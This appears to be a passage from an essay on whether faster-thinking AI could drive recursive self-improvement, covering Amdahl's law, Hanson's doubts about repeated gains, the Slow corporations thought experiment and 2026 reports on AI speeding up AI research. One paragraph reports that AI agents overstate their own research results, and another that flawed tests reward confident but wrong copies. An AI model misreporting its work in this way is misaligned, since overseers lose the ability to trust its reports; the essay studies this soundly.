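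In a contest, though, even a small saving of time can decide who wins. Suppose two companies each need 90 days of experiments and ten days of thought to develop an invention, and the first to finish gets the patent. If one of them thinks 1,000 times faster, it finishes in just over 90 days instead of 100. The gain under Amdahl's law is only 11 per cent, but the faster company wins every time. If the prize were shared in proportion to the work done, the same gain would hardly matter.

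A slow world can even favour the faster side, because people also need time to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if change speeds up, the world will have to deal with new problems much faster than its institutions were designed to. A government that needs six months to pass a law gives a mind running 1,000 times faster 500 years to prepare for it. If that mind and a human rival are waiting a week for the same ship, the fast mind has 19 years to plan for its arrival, although neither will know what is on board until it docks.

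## Whether fast minds could build better minds

Vinge's dog needed somebody else to rewire it. People are better placed to improve their own minds, since they study brains and write programs that do some of their thinking for them. An upload running a million times faster than its keepers could spend its extra centuries trying to design a mind better than its own. If it succeeded, its speed would have led to a better mind, though speed and quality would still be different things.

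### Reaching further by building

In his 2014 book, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises, Bostrom contrasted a mind's direct reach with its *indirect reach*, which also includes what it can achieve by first creating other minds or tools. Speed, collective and quality superintelligences are good at different tasks, so they differ in direct reach. But Bostrom argued that each could eventually create the others, which would give them all the same indirect reach.

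Let *I*(*m*) be everything that *m* could come to understand, plus everything that the minds it could build would understand, and the minds those could build, and so on. According to Vinge's argument, some insights are outside *R*(human), but they could still be inside *I*(human). The builder has to find a design for the better mind, but doesn't have to foresee what that mind will discover. For example, programmers who would lose to any chess master have written programs that beat world champions.

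A dog can't build a mind, so its indirect reach is no larger than its direct reach. This doesn't contradict Bostrom, because his claim is about a speed superintelligence, which by definition can do everything a human can and so has whatever ability people have to study and design minds.

Minds with the same indirect reach can take very different amounts of time to build a better mind. Suppose the design would take a human thinker 10,000 subjective years. An upload of that thinker running a million times faster would finish in less than four days. If the design would take a billion subjective years, the upload would need a thousand calendar years, and a rival with better ideas would probably have finished long before.

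### Finding an improvement and recognising it

To improve on itself, a fast mind must find a change that helps, test it, and recognise from the results that it helped. A digital mind has a great advantage in testing, because it can copy itself and edit the copy without harming the original. The test can also run quickly, since a copy on equally good hardware thinks as fast as the original, whereas a drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond.

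Suppose that one change in a million helps, and that testing a change takes a subjective week. Testing a million changes takes about 19,000 subjective years, which is 19 calendar years at a speedup of 1,000 and one week at a speedup of a million. In this case, speed could make up for not knowing where to look. But if nothing helps until the mind makes the right 20 changes together, out of 100 it could make, a blind search would take far too long even at a speedup of a million.

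Recognising a real improvement may be harder than running the tests. Suppose one change in a million is a real improvement, and the test passes one useless change in a thousand by luck. A million changes would then produce about a thousand false successes and one real one. A fast mind could eliminate almost all the false successes by running three independent rounds of the test. But repetition doesn't correct a fault in the test. If the test favours confident answers, the most confident copy will keep scoring highest, whether or not it is right.

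A lesser mind can sometimes judge a better one. It can check a proof it could never have found, or see which of two minds wins more games of chess. Judging a choice of research question is much harder, because the results may take years and a good choice may look like a mistake to a lesser mind. So speed should help most with improvements whose results the fast mind can check.

### Hanson's doubt about repeated gains

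Even if a fast mind finds one improvement, it may not find many more. In *What is Intelligence?*, posted to the Extropians list, Hanson (1996) replied to Eugene Leitl, who expected minds to improve themselves within weeks or months. Hanson thought people who expected this were imagining "some special central quality" that would suddenly grow once minds could alter their own hardware. Maybe so, he wrote, but maybe being smart is mostly a matter of what we know and how fast we think. In that case, altering the hardware would bring a big one-time jump in speed, followed by diminishing returns as the easy speed-ups ran out. Improvements in basic intelligence might exist, but they might be hard to find.

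In the same post, Hanson paraphrased the view that giving brains better concepts and insights only produces brains of the same intelligence that know more. The paraphrase is easy to mistake for his own opinion. When another member, David Musick, objected, Hanson (1996) explained in a second post two days later that he disagreed with the view. He agreed with Musick that people can become more intelligent by developing better knowledge and thinking skills, but he did not withdraw his doubt about repeated gains from new hardware.

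Hanson suggests that a fast mind can become more intelligent just by learning, and that there may be little else to improve. But pet dogs and home-raised chimpanzees were surrounded by human knowledge and learned very little of it, so something other than speed and knowledge must separate them from us. Hanson's suggestion is more plausible for human minds, especially if Hall is right that people have passed a threshold.

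In his second post, Hanson also named three obvious contributors to the world economy's intelligence: the number of people, the speed of their brains, and their knowledge. He thought the main limit on growth was the cost of filling new brains with knowledge, and that copying an educated upload would greatly reduce it. He guessed that many slower brains would usually do the research, rather than a few very fast and expensive ones. He accepted that growth would speed up, but thought people were wrong to see brain speed as the root cause.

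### When returns diminish too quickly

Whether the improvements continue depends on how quickly they become harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and the amount they do per year is proportional to the software's quality. Let *r* be the number of times the software doubles in quality each time the total research effort to date doubles. To double the quality again, the total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), but the research now goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 times as long as the one before.

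| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 16 days |
| 1 | the same | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 512 years |

Hanson's diminishing returns correspond to a value of *r* below 1, at least once the easy gains are gone. Forethought estimates higher returns in a model of AI systems that improve AI software. Its researchers found that software is probably improving faster than the effort needed to improve it is growing. If so, the first systems that can fully take over AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even without more computing power.

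The researchers also examined two obstacles. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new system could take months. A three-month training run would feel like 250 years to a researcher sped up 1,000 times, who would have ample time to plan the next run but couldn't start it until the current one finished.

Past returns may also be a poor guide, since researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. A physicist in the reading group on Bostrom's book gave the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple and earned a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable experiment might require several perfectly clean layers with wires in exact positions. *Superintelligence 5* also includes a participant's estimate that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of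 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He relied on lists of famous advances, which may include only a few entries per generation however much scientists achieve. He also blamed poor organisation, because scientists can't read most of what others publish. A single fast mind would avoid part of this problem because it would know its own results.

Calling software "twice as good" might mean only that the same mind costs half as much to run. After ten doublings of that kind, its owner could run about a thousand copies for the same money, or perhaps one much faster copy, but the mind itself would be no better.

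### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers treated growth in speed and growth in intelligence as separate. He used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, with or without a speed explosion. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

A speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion. Suppose that uploaded engineers need two subjective years to double the speed of computers, and that they move to the faster machines after each doubling. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on. Twenty doublings take four years less two minutes, and the engineers end up about a million times faster. They have lived through forty subjective years and are no cleverer than that experience has made them. If each new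 computer also takes three months to manufacture, the process takes five years longer, because faster thinking does not shorten the manufacturing time. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the steps that are not sped up limit the overall gain.

Machines could also become more intelligent without thinking faster. If each generation needed two calendar years to design a cleverer one, twenty generations would take forty years. Faster thinking would shorten that time, but it would not guarantee that any generation was cleverer than the last.

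The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Chalmers quotes. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good's argument starts with a machine that is already better than us, so it doesn't explain how a mind that is only faster could start an intelligence explosion.

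Ordinary research could supply that start. If human researchers were going to build Good's machine in fifty years anyway, and the work required only thought, they could build it in 18 days by thinking 1,000 times faster. Speed would give them no new abilities, but the explosion would begin almost half a century sooner. If people could never build such a machine, speeding them up wouldn't help.

### Three imaginary companies

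AI research is the best place to look for evidence, because its researchers are already using fast minds to try to build better ones. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland estimated the effect of much faster researchers by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| Company | Time to do the work | Employees | Quality of researchers |
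|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | none above the present median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | as at a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers match the best humans and work 50 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would progress at least ten times faster than SlowCorp. They argue that if losing so much labour would slow research that much, gaining even more should speed it up by a similar factor. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

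Speed accounts for only part of this. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three because AIs don't stop at night, and an allowance for better coordination, so the AIs think less than 17 times faster than people. AutomatedCorp also has more and better researchers. Even with these advantages, the guess is that 50 times the working time would produce only 20 times the progress, which implies that limited computing power would waste much of the extra labour.

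The comparison may also exaggerate what AutomatedCorp would gain. AI companies have adapted their methods to their present mix of staff and computers. SlowCorp would suffer both from having less labour and from using methods that no longer suited it, while AutomatedCorp would gain only from the extra labour. Greenblatt and Lifland consider a version of this objection that uses a farm as an example. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times the water would hardly help. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the field's computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without hitting such a bottleneck. But if progress depends on experiments with the largest current models, the number of useful experiments may not have grown much, because each one now takes far more computing power.

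Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and have no researchers above our median. Our companies would look to them as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they too might doubt that so much extra labour would be useful. The example is a good reason not to assume that the benefits of faster thinking stop at human speed, though it doesn't show where they do stop.

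### What AI companies reported in 2026

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. However, a November report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Google's competitor Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

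METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Progress on a combined benchmark score was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On those figures, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

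Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

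Some forecasters had expected less. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mainly on the compounding, which assumes that returns won't diminish in the way Hanson expected.

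Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more enthusiastic account than his company's October report. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he describes recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Both accounts can be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI's help might keep progress from slowing. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two accounts, and the head of a company has an interest in presenting its progress favourably.

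Writing code has sped up far more than progress as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers write eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If coding had been half the work, doing it instantly would at most have doubled the pace of progress. The rest of the work includes deciding what to try, where AI still seems weaker. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

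Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this kind of judgement more directly. They asked AI agents to invent a training method that would match the gains from one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the gain. Journals and conferences mostly publish the human ideas that worked, so the test is hard, and most human attempts would probably fail it too. It also covers only one invention. Still, being able to run many experiments did not make up for the agents' lack of a good enough idea. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise", which is a bad sign for any system that has to judge its own improvements.

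None of this isolates the effect of speed, because the AI systems became better as well as faster and more numerous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. The history of AI assistants suggests that speed became much more valuable once the systems were good enough to make use of it. The chatbots of 2023 could write code faster than any person could type, but Anthropic's staff used them mainly for short snippets. The large gains came after the models could handle hours of work by themselves.

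A better experiment would give one research team last year's model at ten times its normal speed and another team this year's model at normal speed. Both teams would have the same computing power for their experiments. If the first team built the better successor, that would be good evidence that speed can substitute for quality in AI research, although people would still be choosing many of the ideas.
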